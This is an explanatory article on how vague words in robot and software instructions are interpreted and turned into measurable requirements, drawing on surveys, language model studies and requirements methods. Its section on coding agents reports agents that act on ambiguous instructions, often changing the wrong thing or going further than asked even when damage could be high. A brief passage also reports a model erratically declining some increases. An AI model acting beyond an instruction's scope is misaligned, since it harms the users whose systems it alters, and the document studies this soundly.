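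Hedges that give a direction can also be ambiguous. For "over" and "above", 42 percent of the ranges started higher than the stated number and the rest included it, so "over 70 centimetres" may or may not include 70 itself, depending on the reader. "At least 70 centimetres" is safer because almost everyone included the 70. For "nearly", some people gave ranges on both sides of the number and others gave ranges only below it.

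### "Just" and "recently"

The manager might rephrase her instruction as "don't move if someone has just passed". *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) models how the meaning of words like "just" changes with the event. It uses data from the researchers' own earlier survey, which covered six events (from brushing teeth to getting married), four expressions ("just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago") and seven elapsed times for each combination. A hundred native English speakers answered for each event. They read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, and rated the statement that Tom had his birthday recently. The researchers rescaled the 16,800 ratings to a 0-to-1 scale.

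The model has two steps. It first converts the elapsed time *t* into a number *x* that takes the event into account:

$$x = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sigma_e}\right)$$

The symbol Φ stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and σ<sub>e</sub> is a timescale fitted to each event. At the moment of the event *x* is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as time passes. The second step gives the degree to which the expression applies:

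$$\text{degree} = e^{-k^2/2}, \qquad k = \frac{x-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}$$

*k* measures how far *x* lies from μ<sub>a</sub>, the value at which the expression fits best. Each expression has its own μ<sub>a</sub> and σ<sub>a</sub>, which stay the same for every event. For "recently" they are 0.45 and 0.09.

The formula shows when "recently" has faded to a degree of 0.25. The degree equals 0.25 when *k* is 1.665, which puts *x* at 1.665 × 0.09 above 0.45, or 0.60. A bell curve has 60 percent of its area below 0.253, so *t* must be 0.253 times σ<sub>e</sub>. The timescale for brushing teeth is 935 minutes, which gives 237 minutes, or 3.9 hours. The timescale for a vacation is 396,579 minutes, which gives just under 70 days. "I brushed my teeth recently" after four hours is thus about as doubtful as "I was on vacation recently" after ten weeks. The same calculation for other events and for "just" gives:

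| Event | "Just" falls to 0.25 after | "Recently" falls to 0.25 after |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 1.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Birthday | 26 days | 55 days |
| Vacation | 32 days | 70 days |
| Marriage | 190 days | 410 days |

A degree of 0.25 is a point on a fitted curve of ratings. It doesn't mean that a quarter of people would use the word.

In the model, the events differ only in timescale. Whatever the expression, a vacation takes 424 times as long as brushing teeth to reach the same degree. The model therefore needs only 14 fitted values, compared with 48 for a separate bell curve for every pair of event and expression. The average error was 0.20 either way, so the simplification barely reduced accuracy. That error is large on a scale from 0 to 1, but Kenneweg and colleagues measured it against individual ratings, and no single curve can match every rating when people disagree.

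The curves are least convincing very close to the event. Since *x* never drops below 0.5 and "recently" peaks at 0.45, the model gives "recently" a degree of at most 0.86, even at the instant the event happens. The model also has no timescale for a person walking past a robot. Older research suggests that an event's usual duration and frequency set its timescale, so the timescale for passing in a corridor is probably far shorter than for brushing teeth. Measuring how much shorter would require another survey.

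### How satisfied people are with the timing

A wait can fit the word used to describe it and still annoy everyone. In *Robot Tasks with Fuzzy Time Requirements from Natural Language Instructions*, Sucker, Neubauer and Henrich (2024) therefore asked about satisfaction rather than whether the word fit. A satisfaction function gives how satisfied a person would be, from 0 to 1, at each possible value of a parameter, which in their study was the time at which a task starts.

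Thirty-two people each read 14 instructions, such as "The assignment should start in 30 minutes!", and used a computer mouse to draw how their satisfaction would change over the next hour. The instructions used "in", "before" or "after" with times from "now" to 30 minutes, and some added "approximately". Participants knew that whoever did the task was busy with other work and could not be perfectly punctual.

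The researchers took the median of the drawn curves at each moment and fitted simple shapes to the result. They had expected a bell curve for "in" instructions, but a trapezoid fitted better, with errors between 0.084 and 0.206 against 0.221 to 0.890 for the bell. A trapezoid of this kind is

$$\psi(t) = \max\!\left(0,\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{t-a}{b-a},\ \frac{d-t}{d-c}\right)\right)$$

Satisfaction rises from 0 at time *a* to 1 at *b*, stays at 1 until *c*, and falls back to 0 at *d*. For "before", satisfaction was highest from the start until the stated time. For "after", it peaked at the stated time and then slowly declined, so people who say "after ten minutes" apparently mean fairly soon after. The researchers had expected it to stay high from the stated time onwards.

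Such a curve helps a robot with conflicting instructions. Suppose two five-minute deliveries should both start "in ten minutes", and both satisfaction functions have *a* = 5, *b* = 8, *c* = 12 and *d* = 20. Sucker and colleagues multiply the satisfactions and look for the schedule with the highest product. If the robot starts the first delivery at minute 8 and the second at minute 13, the satisfactions are 1 and 0.875, and the product is 0.875. Starting both a minute earlier would make the second delivery perfect but lower the first to 0.67. If the robot had only a single exact time for each delivery, it could determine only that it could not satisfy both.

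People tolerated larger deviations when the stated time was further off. The median curve was nearly three times as wide for "in 30 minutes" as for "now", with about eight times the variance. Part of this difference comes from the task itself, because nobody can start before "now" and so the curve for "now" can extend in only one direction. The trend is still plausible, since a five-minute delay matters less to someone who expected to wait half an hour.

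Half of the participants read that a robot would do the task and half that a person would. The researchers expected people to be stricter with the robot, but the drawn curves had a larger spread for the robot in 12 of the 14 instructions, which suggests more leniency. On a separate question about a start three minutes late, however, the most common rating was the lowest possible for the robot and a middling one for the person. The difference in the answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.267), though 16 people per group may have been too few to detect a real effect. The study therefore doesn't establish whether people are more lenient with robots or with other people.

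The sample was also narrow. Most participants were students or employees of one German university, all were between 21 and 35, and 26 of the 32 were men. Nobody watched a robot, so the study could not detect preferences that people discover only when a machine is moving towards them. None of the instructions involved times on the scale of seconds. An engineer can use the trapezoid shape for the hospital robot's pause, but has to get the values for its four corners from people on the ward.

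### Disagreement between people and within one person

Some of the variation in these studies comes from context, since "a few" Facebook friends means a different number than "a few" smartphones. But people also gave different answers to identical questions. They may have different thresholds, or each person may be unsure, and an average doesn't show which is the case.

Suppose five nurses at one hospital have sharp thresholds for "clear" at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 centimetres, so three of them say the robot is clear at 75 centimetres. At a second hospital, all five nurses waver, and each says "clear" at 75 centimetres on three days out of five. The average response curve can look the same in both hospitals. An engineer at the first hospital can find out who needs 90 centimetres and why, while a nurse at the second may answer differently if asked again next week.

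In *Uncovering the Structure of Semantic Representations Using a Computational Model of Decision-Making*, Ramotowska, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to each person separately. Participants read a sentence such as "Most of the gleerbs are feezda" and then a percentage, and judged whether the sentence was true. The invented words prevented them from relying on their knowledge of the world. In the model, evidence for "true" or "false" builds up until the person answers. A person's threshold for "most" is the percentage at which the evidence favours neither answer. Response times helped to estimate this threshold, because people tend to answer slowly when the evidence is weak.

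A sizeable minority of people seem to have their own threshold for "most", although logicians usually treat it as equivalent to "more than half", with a threshold of 50 percent. In the first experiment, fixing the threshold for "more than half" and "fewer than half" at 50 percent improved the model for 57 of the 72 people analysed. Fixing it for "most" as well improved the model for only 41. People also slowed down near their own threshold for "most" but not for "more than half", so they were less sure of themselves when a proportion was close to their threshold for "most".

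A second experiment tested 64 people twice, about two weeks apart. Their thresholds stayed stable, which suggests that much of the disagreement about "most" comes from differences between people. But the result may not apply to "clear". Ramotowska and colleagues mention earlier research in which people changed their criteria over time when judging everyday categories, such as whether chess is a sport. Someone's idea of a clear distance may also depend on how tired they are or what they are carrying, which are not factors in judging percentages of gleerbs.

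People can also adjust quickly to how somebody else uses a word. Cao and Schuster, in *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, first asked 20 people what a man in an airport queue would say when a sign showed his waiting time. "I'll be here for a bit" was popular at 15 minutes and rare at 45, and "for a while" became more popular as the wait grew. At 30 minutes the two phrases were about equally likely.

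The researchers then played recordings of the man to 60 new participants. Half of them heard him say "for a bit" five times when the sign showed 30 minutes, and "for a while" five times at 45. The other half heard "for a bit" at 15 minutes and "for a while" at 30. Afterwards, when the sign showed 30 minutes, the first group expected "for a bit" and the second expected "for a while", so ten relevant examples had shifted the boundary. The man could read the exact time on the sign, so participants had no reason to think he had misjudged the wait. The first group also saw longer waits on average, and Cao and Schuster accept that this might explain part of the shift, much as typical collections changed the meaning of "a few" glicks.

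Thresholds can therefore be stable when nobody tries to change them and still shift after a few minutes of examples. New nurses may learn what their manager means by "a couple of seconds" by working with her, and a robot could in principle learn it from the same examples. But her usage shows only what she means, and a visitor in the corridor who has never met her has a different threshold.

### What language models do with vague words

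A language model can answer thousands of such questions in an afternoon, so asking one is a quick alternative to asking people. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, turns words into numbers. The model controlled an invented planning system in which three tasks shared 100 percent of a team's time. It received requests such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set a new percentage. Tabach used ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and repeated each request 30 times. The tests were run with and without a stated starting value and at two settings for randomness, for a total of 6,620 runs.

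With no starting value stated and randomness at its lowest, the ten words produced only five distinct medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" produced 50 percent every time. "Drastically" and "dramatically" both produced 70 percent. "Moderately" produced 45 percent, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model treated the word as advice to be moderate. Otherwise, the outputs broadly followed the order Tabach expected.

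The other requests also included the current percentage, which ranged from 0 to 89. In those requests, the starting value accounted for far more of the variation in the model's outputs than the word did (0.782 against 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some of that difference is arithmetic, because an answer that follows "increase" must be above 10 when the starting value is 10 and above 75 when it is 75. The answers would therefore vary with the starting value even if each word always added the same amount.

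The size of the increase is more informative. When the starting value was 0 or 5 percent, strong words produced outputs about 40 points higher than weak ones. At 50 percent the gap was 5 points, and at 75 percent all ten words produced 80, even though a slight increase from 75 could be 77 and a drastic one 95. Overall, the starting value mattered more than the word, but for starting values of 25 percent or less, the word mattered about five times as much as the starting value.

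At 89 percent, the model's behaviour became erratic. At the lowest randomness setting, it declined to change anything in all 30 runs when given "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly". It declined in 29 of the 30 runs with "dramatically", but only twice with "drastically", otherwise raising the value to about 91. A user who treats "dramatically" and "drastically" as synonyms could not predict this difference.

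Tabach draws cautious conclusions because the study covers one model, one invented task and only increases. It included no request for an increase without an adverb, so 50 percent might be the model's answer to any request for "more". The researcher chose the order of the ten words, and the survey of people using the same words was only planned, so nobody can say that the model did worse than a person would. People gave almost identical ranges for "about", "around", "approximately" and "roughly", so they might treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same too.

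### Can a model stand in for people?

*VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) compared people and models directly by asking both the same questions about 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 objects of some kind. Each of 203 English speakers used a slider to rate 100 statements, such as "There are many horses in the image", from completely inaccurate to completely accurate. The statements used "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no quantity word. The researchers then tested five models that handle both images and text.

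The researchers first measured the probability each model assigned to each statement as an answer to a question about the amount. LLaVA-OneVision came closest to the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.54 for "a lot of", 0.52 for "many" and 0.22 for "some", where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Two other models hardly distinguished the phrases. When the researchers instead asked the models to describe the image, without mentioning the amount, most models' patterns changed and the resemblance to the human ratings disappeared.

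The researchers also asked the models to rate the statements on a scale, as the people had done. Two models generally failed to give a number. The other three mostly chose values at or near the ends of the scale, whereas the people's average ratings rose or fell gradually as the number of objects grew. The two LLaVA models accepted "some" for any number of objects, although people found it less fitting as the number rose. A model's ratings did not match the probabilities it had given to the same statements. An engineer could therefore get different thresholds by asking a model for a suitable distance and by asking it whether 70 centimetres is clear.

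These correlations probably understate the agreement somewhat. The 20,300 human ratings cover about 6,500 combinations of image and statement, and an average of roughly three ratings per combination is noisy. The models were also fairly small open ones from 2023 and 2024, and today's best models are much more capable. Results for other kinds of words are mixed. Wong and colleagues cite one study in which language models turned "probably" and "unlikely" into probabilities much as people do, and another in which three models' choices among nine quantity words for images showed no correlation with people's choices.

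On this evidence, a model can't replace asking people, but it can help prepare the questions. It could generate a range of clearances to test, such as 40 to 120 centimetres, or list two readings of "after someone passes". The people who answer will correct any poor suggestions.

A better model would remove some of these problems but not the most serious one, which is that thirty runs of a model show how consistent it is, not what thirty people think. Turning up the randomness does not change that. It spread the answers out in Tabach's test, but nothing connects the extra answers to patients who want more room or porters who want less. Even if a model predicted the average rating perfectly, that average could be the same for five nurses with five sharp thresholds as for five nurses who waver.

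A hospital that still wants to use a model this way can check it with a small test. It could show twenty patients and staff the robot passing at several distances, give the model the same cases, and compare the whole response curves, including how much people disagree. A match would be some reason to trust the model on similar questions about the same corridor and robot. Without such a check, the model's 70 centimetres is a guess, and the engineer should record it as one. The same is true of a value that an agent guesses while writing the robot's code when it could have asked the manager.

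## Finding vague terms in written requirements

An agent or an engineer can ask the manager for a distance only if they notice that her instruction lacks one. On a large project, her instruction would be one of hundreds of written requirements, and people could read it many times without questioning the word "clear". Requirements engineers look for such words with checklists, templates and, more recently, software that asks the author questions.

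### Wording that nobody can test

The international standard for requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, has a clause on "requirement language criteria" in its current edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2018). Modern Requirements, a software vendor, explains that under the standard, a complete requirement states every threshold and condition that a reader needs, and a verifiable one avoids subjective words such as "user-friendly". The vendor rewrites the vague requirement "Increase website speed" as "Increase website loading speed by 1 second". The new version has a number, but a tester still wouldn't know which page to load or on what connection.

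Another vendor's guide, Jama Software's *How to Avoid Ambiguous Requirements in Software Engineering*, lists kinds of words that reviewers should flag, including vague quantifiers ("several", "approximately") and open-ended directions ("minimize", "as efficient as possible"). The guide gives the example of a requirement that a vehicle door "shall open immediately upon stopping", which nobody can verify because "immediately" has no defined limit.

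A reviewer with this list would probably catch "a couple of seconds" in the robot's instruction, since "a couple" is much like "several". The reviewer might miss "clear", because it is harmless in requirements such as "clear the error log". Reviewers can't use a list of words to find an omission, such as the missing speed limit.

### Fit criteria

Volere, a method by the consultants Suzanne and James Robertson, attaches a fit criterion to every requirement. Atlantic Systems Guild's *Atomic Requirements* defines this as a measurement that lets people test "non-subjectively" whether a solution meets the requirement. O'Reilly's *Fit Criteria and Rationale*, a chapter of the Robertsons' textbook, gives the example of a rope "of a suitable size". The requirement becomes testable when it specifies a rope "2 centimeters in diameter and 2 meters long".

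A fit criterion for the hospital robot might be: "In 100 recorded passes in the ward corridor, the gap between the robot and the nearest person is always at least 70 centimetres." Writing this criterion raises questions that were easy to miss in the original instruction. The engineer has to decide whether to measure the gap to a patient's body or to her drip stand, and whether a nurse loading the robot counts as "the nearest person".

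Atlantic Systems Guild's *Volere Template* (2003) first tests a requirement by whether someone can write an adequate criterion for it. If nobody can, the requirement is ambiguous or poorly understood. Writing a criterion doesn't prove that the requirement is understood, though, because anyone can type "70 centimetres" without knowing what the manager wants. The template also calls the criterion an objective measure of the requirement's meaning. That is too strong for a word like "clear", because someone has to choose the 70 from a range of distances where it is doubtful whether the word applies.

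Some engineers see no need for a separate acceptance criterion. In RE Magazine's *Sharing my doubts on acceptance criteria*, the consultant Karol Frühauf pointed out that if a requirement gives the exact colour code for blue lines, the criterion can only repeat it. He accepted that a requirement that says only "blue" might need one, such as darker than the Swiss summer sky but less dark than ripe plums in September.

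Suzanne Robertson replied that requirements often come from business experts who "do not communicate in precisely measurable terms", so the analyst has to derive the criterion. She keeps the expert's own sentence next to the criterion because, in her experience, experts recognise their own words and are much harder to involve in later changes if only the measurement is left. She also records the reason for the requirement. The robot's file would then contain "keep clear of people", the 70 centimetres, and perhaps a note that patients on crutches need room to turn. If those patients later move to another ward, the manager can see that the reason for the 70 centimetres no longer applies.

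### "Keep clear" in Planguage

A fit criterion usually sets a single pass mark. Planguage, a keyword language for requirements that the consultant Tom Gilb developed, separates the scale from the way of measuring and allows several levels on the same scale. With invented numbers, "keep clear" might become:

| Keyword | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gist | The robot keeps clear of people. |
| Scale | Smallest gap in centimetres, during one pass, between the robot with its load and a person with anything they are holding or leaning on |
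| Meter | A ceiling camera records 100 passes, spread over mornings, visiting times and nights |
| Past | 55 (porters with trolleys) |
| Tolerable | 50 |
| Goal | 70 |
| Wish | 90 (patients on crutches) |

"Tolerable" is the level below which the robot has failed, "Goal" is the level the project commits to, and "Wish" is a level somebody would like but that isn't promised. The manager and the engineer can therefore agree on how to measure the gap even if they disagree about the number. The levels also help when a nurse walking beside a patient leaves the robot only half a metre, because the robot can pass at 50 centimetres there and aim for 70 elsewhere.

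Planguage also has notation for doubt. Writers put angle brackets around a word or value that still needs work, and use an arrow to point to its source. An engineer could write `Goal: <70> <- programmer's guess` to show later readers that 70 is a guess that still needs work.

The choice of scale can matter more than the levels set on it. Suppose someone steps into the robot's path when it is 70 centimetres away. A robot travelling at 0.3 metres per second would reach them in 2.3 seconds, and one travelling at 1 metre per second would reach them in 0.7 seconds. If the manager wanted the robot not to startle anyone, time to contact might be a better scale than distance, whatever level was set for distance.

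### Requirements that stay graded

Reviewers normally remove phrases like "as many as possible". RELAX, a requirements language from 2010, allows them for systems whose surroundings change in ways the designers can't foresee. Strict requirements use a plain SHALL, while flexible ones add phrases such as AS MANY AS POSSIBLE or AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO. A system satisfies a flexible requirement to some degree between 0 and 1.

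Anggraini and Martin (2017), in *Fuzzy Representation for Flexible Requirement Satisfaction*, applied RELAX to a refrigerator for an older woman living with assistance. One requirement says that the fridge "SHALL detect and communicate information with AS MANY food packages AS POSSIBLE". If the fridge misses *m* packages and the designer tolerates up to *r* misses, the degree of satisfaction is

$$f(m) = \frac{(r+1)-m}{r+1} \quad \text{if } m \le r, \text{ and otherwise } 0$$

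With ten packages and *r* = 3, the degree is 1 when the fridge finds all ten, 0.75 when it finds nine, 0.25 when it finds seven and 0 when it finds fewer. In a simulation of 40 days, the fridge found fewer than seven only once. This is consistent with a sensor that detects each package independently with probability 0.9, which would find at least seven on 98.7 percent of days but all ten on only 35 percent. A useful fridge would therefore fail a strict requirement to find all ten on most days.

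Somebody still had to choose the tolerance of three packages and the straight-line drop in satisfaction. The fridge must also suggest a diet AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO 1,600 calories a day, a figure that Anggraini and Martin took from an online calculator.

The formula also needs care if an engineer uses it for the robot's pause. Suppose the ideal wait and the tolerance are both two seconds. A wait that is one second off scores (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. If the engineer measures in tenths of a second, the same wait scores (21 − 10)/21, or 0.52. The "+1" makes sense for counting packages, but with time it makes the satisfaction score depend on the unit.

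The phrase AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO is a poor fit for clearance. If a robot's target distance from a patient is 90 centimetres, it would score lower for keeping 120 centimetres away, even though the patient would be unlikely to object. A satisfaction function that rises with distance and then stays flat would suit the patient better. Other requirements, such as never hitting anyone, should remain strict.

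### The dressing robot

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) used NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) to rewrite a full set of 146 ordinary-English requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. Three of the four researchers had earlier helped derive these requirements from an analysis of what could go wrong. FRET accepts a restricted English with separate slots for elements such as the condition, the timing and the required response, and translates it into temporal logic, the family of formal languages that includes STL.

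An expert on robot-assisted dressing first reviewed all 146 requirements. Two researchers then formalised them, and the dressing expert and a FRET expert checked every result. The work took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert about unclear requirements, an average of roughly four minutes per requirement across all 146.

The researchers ended up with 117 distinct formal requirements. Some of the original requirements contained several rules. For example, one about a user blocking the robot's path became three: pause and remind the user to keep still, warn a user who moves out of range, and make an emergency stop. The rule about pausing was identical to one from a different stage of dressing, so the researchers counted the two as one.

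The tool's timing slot forced them to decide what several vague terms meant:

| Original wording | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Take corrective action "in a timely manner" | Within 30 seconds |
| "Timely" in another requirement | Within 5 ticks |
| Detect potential collisions "with a high level of accuracy" | Detect them with a probability of at least 0.9 |
| "Immediately" stop after losing track of the user | Stop at the same time step |
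| Respond appropriately "to avoid prolonged waiting" | After `task_time_bound_exceeded`, pause and ask the user |

"Timely" can reasonably have two values, since the two requirements concern different situations. The units are less clear. A tick is one step of the model's clock, and the formula for the 30-second rule counts 30 steps. If each step lasts one second, the other limit of five ticks is five seconds, but if a step is shorter, 30 steps take less than 30 seconds.

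"Immediately" appears in 44 of the 117 requirements, more than any other timing. FRET gives the word an exact meaning in the model, but Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that a physical robot responds without delay. An engineer testing the real arm still needs a limit in milliseconds.

The 0.9 allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten. If a dressing session involved 20 potential collisions and the misses were independent, the robot would detect all 20 only 12 percent of the time. The formula also ignores false alarms, so a sensor that constantly reported a collision would satisfy it without being accurate. Two other requirements in the paper, both about understanding speech, also use 0.9, so the figure may have been a conventional value for "high" rather than one worked out for collisions.

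A requirement can be formally correct and still be as vague as the English sentence it replaced. The researchers replaced "prolonged" with a named condition instead of a number, so somebody has to decide later when the time limit has passed. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from an aircraft engine, where the controller must "satisfy (controlObjectives)" when sensors fail. Those objectives include keeping various errors within acceptable limits, but the name doesn't specify the limits. The team had to talk to its industrial partner and study test cases, and it expanded the 14 original requirements to 42.

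The numbers for the dressing robot came from the dressing expert's experience running laboratory experiments. Chakraborty and colleagues mention the two experts but don't report consulting anyone the robot would dress. The expert had presumably seen how people react when a robot pulls a sleeve over their arm, so the numbers weren't arbitrary. But someone whose arm is stuck may find 30 seconds very long, and she would be the one hit if the robot failed to detect a collision. The researchers also didn't systematically record how many points they clarified or how each one changed the formulas, so a later engineer can't tell how firmly the expert held any particular number.

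FRET found contradictions. One rule required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, while two others required it to use more than one form of communication before confirming. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a correction but didn't report whether it removed the conflict. This kind of check can show that no robot could obey all the rules, but it would not detect that someone had changed 30 seconds to 300.

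### Software that asks the questions

ClarifySTL, the system from Fang and colleagues, automates the conversation with the expert. It sorts vagueness into three types, according to which part of an STL formula is missing:

- *Temporal* vagueness leaves out a time, as in "within the next period of time".
- *Numerical* vagueness leaves out a value, as in "speed is high" for "speed exceeds 50".
- *Conditional* vagueness leaves out a logical connection, as in "speed > 50, brake activates", which lacks the "if" and "then".

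A requirement goes through these steps:

1. A detector, which is a small language model trained for the purpose, decides whether the requirement is vague and in what way.
2. A larger model writes a question about the missing part.
3. The user answers, and the larger model rewrites the requirement to include the answer.
4. The detector reads the new version, and the loop repeats until it finds nothing missing.
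5. Another detector looks for ambiguity. If it finds any, the system produces several possible formulas, translates them back into English and asks the user about the differences.
6. A language model turns the final sentence into STL.

This took an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement on one of the test sets. Replacing the specialised question writer for vagueness with general prompting raised the average to 6.5 rounds and made the formulas less accurate.

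GPT-4o created training examples for the vagueness detector by making complete requirements vague, so the gaps were known. The detector then classified 91.1 percent of new examples correctly, compared with 79.3 percent for three computer science students with some training and 67.6 percent for the best general-purpose model, from 2025. It did about as well on defective requirements from two existing datasets. But software also generated most of the text in those datasets, so the detector may be less accurate on requirements written by ward managers.

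ClarifySTL's final formulas were also closer to the reference formulas. On the two datasets, 67 and 71 percent of their symbols matched, compared with 53 and 57 percent for the best earlier system. This score includes matching symbols from partly correct formulas, so it doesn't measure the share of requirements that ClarifySTL translated correctly. In a separate test on generated signals, ClarifySTL's formulas produced the same result as the reference formulas 83 and 85 percent of the time.

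Asking questions did not always improve accuracy. Fang and colleagues also had five general-purpose models ask their own questions, without ClarifySTL's trained detectors. On one dataset, all five became about four to six points more accurate than when they translated the requirements directly. On the other, all five became about one to three points less accurate, which suggests that asking a poor question can do more harm than guessing.

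Ten researchers and graduate students, each with at least three years' experience of STL, answered the questions. Three of them clarified each defective requirement, and the resulting formulas matched 87 percent of the time. Fang and colleagues don't say where these people got their numbers. Three people who each made up a value for "high speed" would be unlikely to agree so often, so the participants may have had some shared clue to the intended value. The experiment tests how well ClarifySTL uses a number that somebody can already supply, which is easier than finding out what a ward manager wants.

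An earlier system has the same limitation. *Systematic Translation from Natural Language Robot Task Descriptions to STL* (Mohammadinejad, Paul and colleagues, 2025) translates commands such as "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube" into formulas. The software generated nine possible formulas for this command and eliminated six by asking whether the order mattered. The formula it finally chose gives the robot 15 seconds to turn on the lamp and another 10 to pick up the cube, although the command mentions no times. The researchers tested the system with an "oracle user", who always knows the right answer.

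### A correct answer in the wrong formula

ClarifySTL's own two-signal example shows that software can misuse a number after the user has supplied it. The user wanted signal *x*<sub>2</sub> to decrease by 0.5 over the 30 seconds after signal *x*<sub>1</sub> first exceeds 0.2, at some point between seconds 10 and 150. The software rewrote the sentence to say that *x*<sub>2</sub> "will decrease 0.5", but its formula requires *x*<sub>2</sub> to be *below* 0.5 for the first 30 seconds of the run.

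Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> first exceeds 0.2 at second 100. Two possible runs show what the formula does:

| Behaviour of *x*<sub>2</sub> | What the user asked for? | Satisfies the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.4 throughout | No, it never decreases | Yes |
| Stays at 3.0 until second 100, then falls steadily to 2.5 by second 130 | Yes | No |

The formula accepts the wrong run and rejects the right one. The loop didn't catch this error because the vagueness detector looks for missing information, and "decrease 0.5" contains a number. The phrase could still mean "decrease by 0.5" or "decrease to 0.5", but the ambiguity question was only about the 30 seconds. The user can check each rewritten sentence, but nobody checks the formula after the last step.

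The correct requirement is also awkward to write in STL. A basic STL condition looks at signals at a single moment, while a decrease compares two moments. An engineer can get round this by defining two extra signals: *cross*, which is true when *x*<sub>1</sub> first exceeds 0.2, and *fall*, which is how far *x*<sub>2</sub> drops over the following 30 seconds. The requirement is then

$$G_{[10,150]}\,(\mathit{cross} \rightarrow \mathit{fall} \ge 0.5)$$

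This formula rejects the first run and accepts the second.

The error may be unusual, since human judges rated at least 95 percent of ClarifySTL's formulas correct when the original problem was a missing number. But a similar error on the ward would be hard to spot. If the manager says that the robot should slow down by 0.5 metres per second near patients, a robot travelling at 1.2 should drop to 0.7. If the formula instead limits the speed to below 0.5, the robot would move more slowly than she wanted, but she would still see the right number in the file.

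### Agents that guess

ClarifySTL is designed to always look for gaps, whereas an ordinary coding agent has to decide whether to stop and ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents were five combinations of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) with coding tools, and they could act without human approval.

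The agents acted in 48 to 83 percent of runs, depending on the combination. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of cases. When the instruction named the object exactly, 67.9 percent of actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6 percent for the least definite references, such as "the old one" or "the stale config". The agents acted almost as often when the potential damage was high (64.0 percent of runs) as when it was low (65.5 percent).

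Haiku asked a question in 44.5 percent of runs when working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while DeepSeek asked in 1.7 percent. Agents asked more often as the object became less certain. As the intended action became less clear, Haiku's rate in Claude Code rose from 30 to 63 percent, then fell to 50 percent for the vaguest wording. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when it can see four possible branches, but nothing concrete to ask about when the intention is vague.

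If they are right, a missing threshold may be especially easy to overlook, because "keep clear" doesn't suggest a short list of distances to choose from. The experiment didn't test this directly, since none of its three variations removed an amount. The models were also small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave better. The surrounding software also matters. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's own coding tool but in only 10.5 percent in another, perhaps because OpenAI's tool gives the model an explicit way to ask.

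Robots that learn from demonstrations face a similar problem. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They first showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked how they would tell another person to do each one. As tasks grew from one step to three or more, the average instruction grew only from 9.1 to 15.8 words. People described every step separately for the simplest tasks, but for the longest they described only about a fifth as many steps as the task required.

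Xu and Wu then tested three models on 120 tasks. The models acted on each instruction as given. The best model succeeded 38.0 percent of the time when the instruction spelled everything out, and 35.2 percent when the model had to work out from the scene what a phrase like "the bin on the left" referred to. Its success rate fell to 26.9 percent when the instruction left out objects or destinations, and to 22.8 percent when the instruction gave only the purpose.

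The missing details in this study were objects, actions and steps, and a robot that lacks one of these often visibly fails. A missing clearance is harder to notice. The hospital robot can deliver every box of medicine to the right ward, and get a perfect score on a test that counts deliveries, while passing much too close to patients.

### Why "What value?" often fails

If the software detects the gap, it may ask the ward manager, "What value should the clearance have?" But she may not have a value in mind. She may say "an arm's length", which uses a different scale, or "enough that nobody jumps", which gives a purpose. She may also say "70 centimetres" because the question seems to require a number and she is busy.

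ClarifySTL handles the last answer best, although that answer may be the least informative. When a reply doesn't supply the missing information, the system asks the user to restate what she means, so a manager who keeps talking about people jumping will get the same kind of question again. She can tell the software that her requirement isn't vague, and it will move on without changing the sentence. Fang and colleagues don't describe a way for her to say that the requirement is vague and that she has no number. If she says it isn't vague just to escape the questions, a language model will have to supply the value when it writes the formula.

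The dressing expert could answer such questions because of years of experiments with the same kind of robot. Most people who give instructions have no comparable experience, so Robertson leaves the analyst to derive the measurement. "Enough that nobody jumps" is a good start for an analyst, who can have the robot pass people at several distances and watch how they react. Until then, the engineer can put the 70 in angle brackets and look for questions the manager can answer.

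## Asking questions that locate a threshold

Asking for a number is only one way to find a threshold, and each kind of question requires the person to know something different. For example, a manager who can't say how many centimetres count as "clear" can usually say whether a robot that just passed her came too close.

| Format | On the ward | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a number | "How many centimetres should the robot keep away?" | Her limit, and what it is in centimetres |
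| Adjusting | She moves a slider, or stops an approaching robot with a button | When the robot has reached her limit |
| Judging single cases | The robot passes at 80 cm. "Was it clear of you?" | How that one pass seemed to her |
| Comparing two cases | The robot passes at 60 cm, then at 90 cm. "Which was better?" | Which pass she preferred |
| Correcting a default | "The robot keeps 70 cm away. Should we change that?" | Whether 70 cm is wrong, and in which direction |

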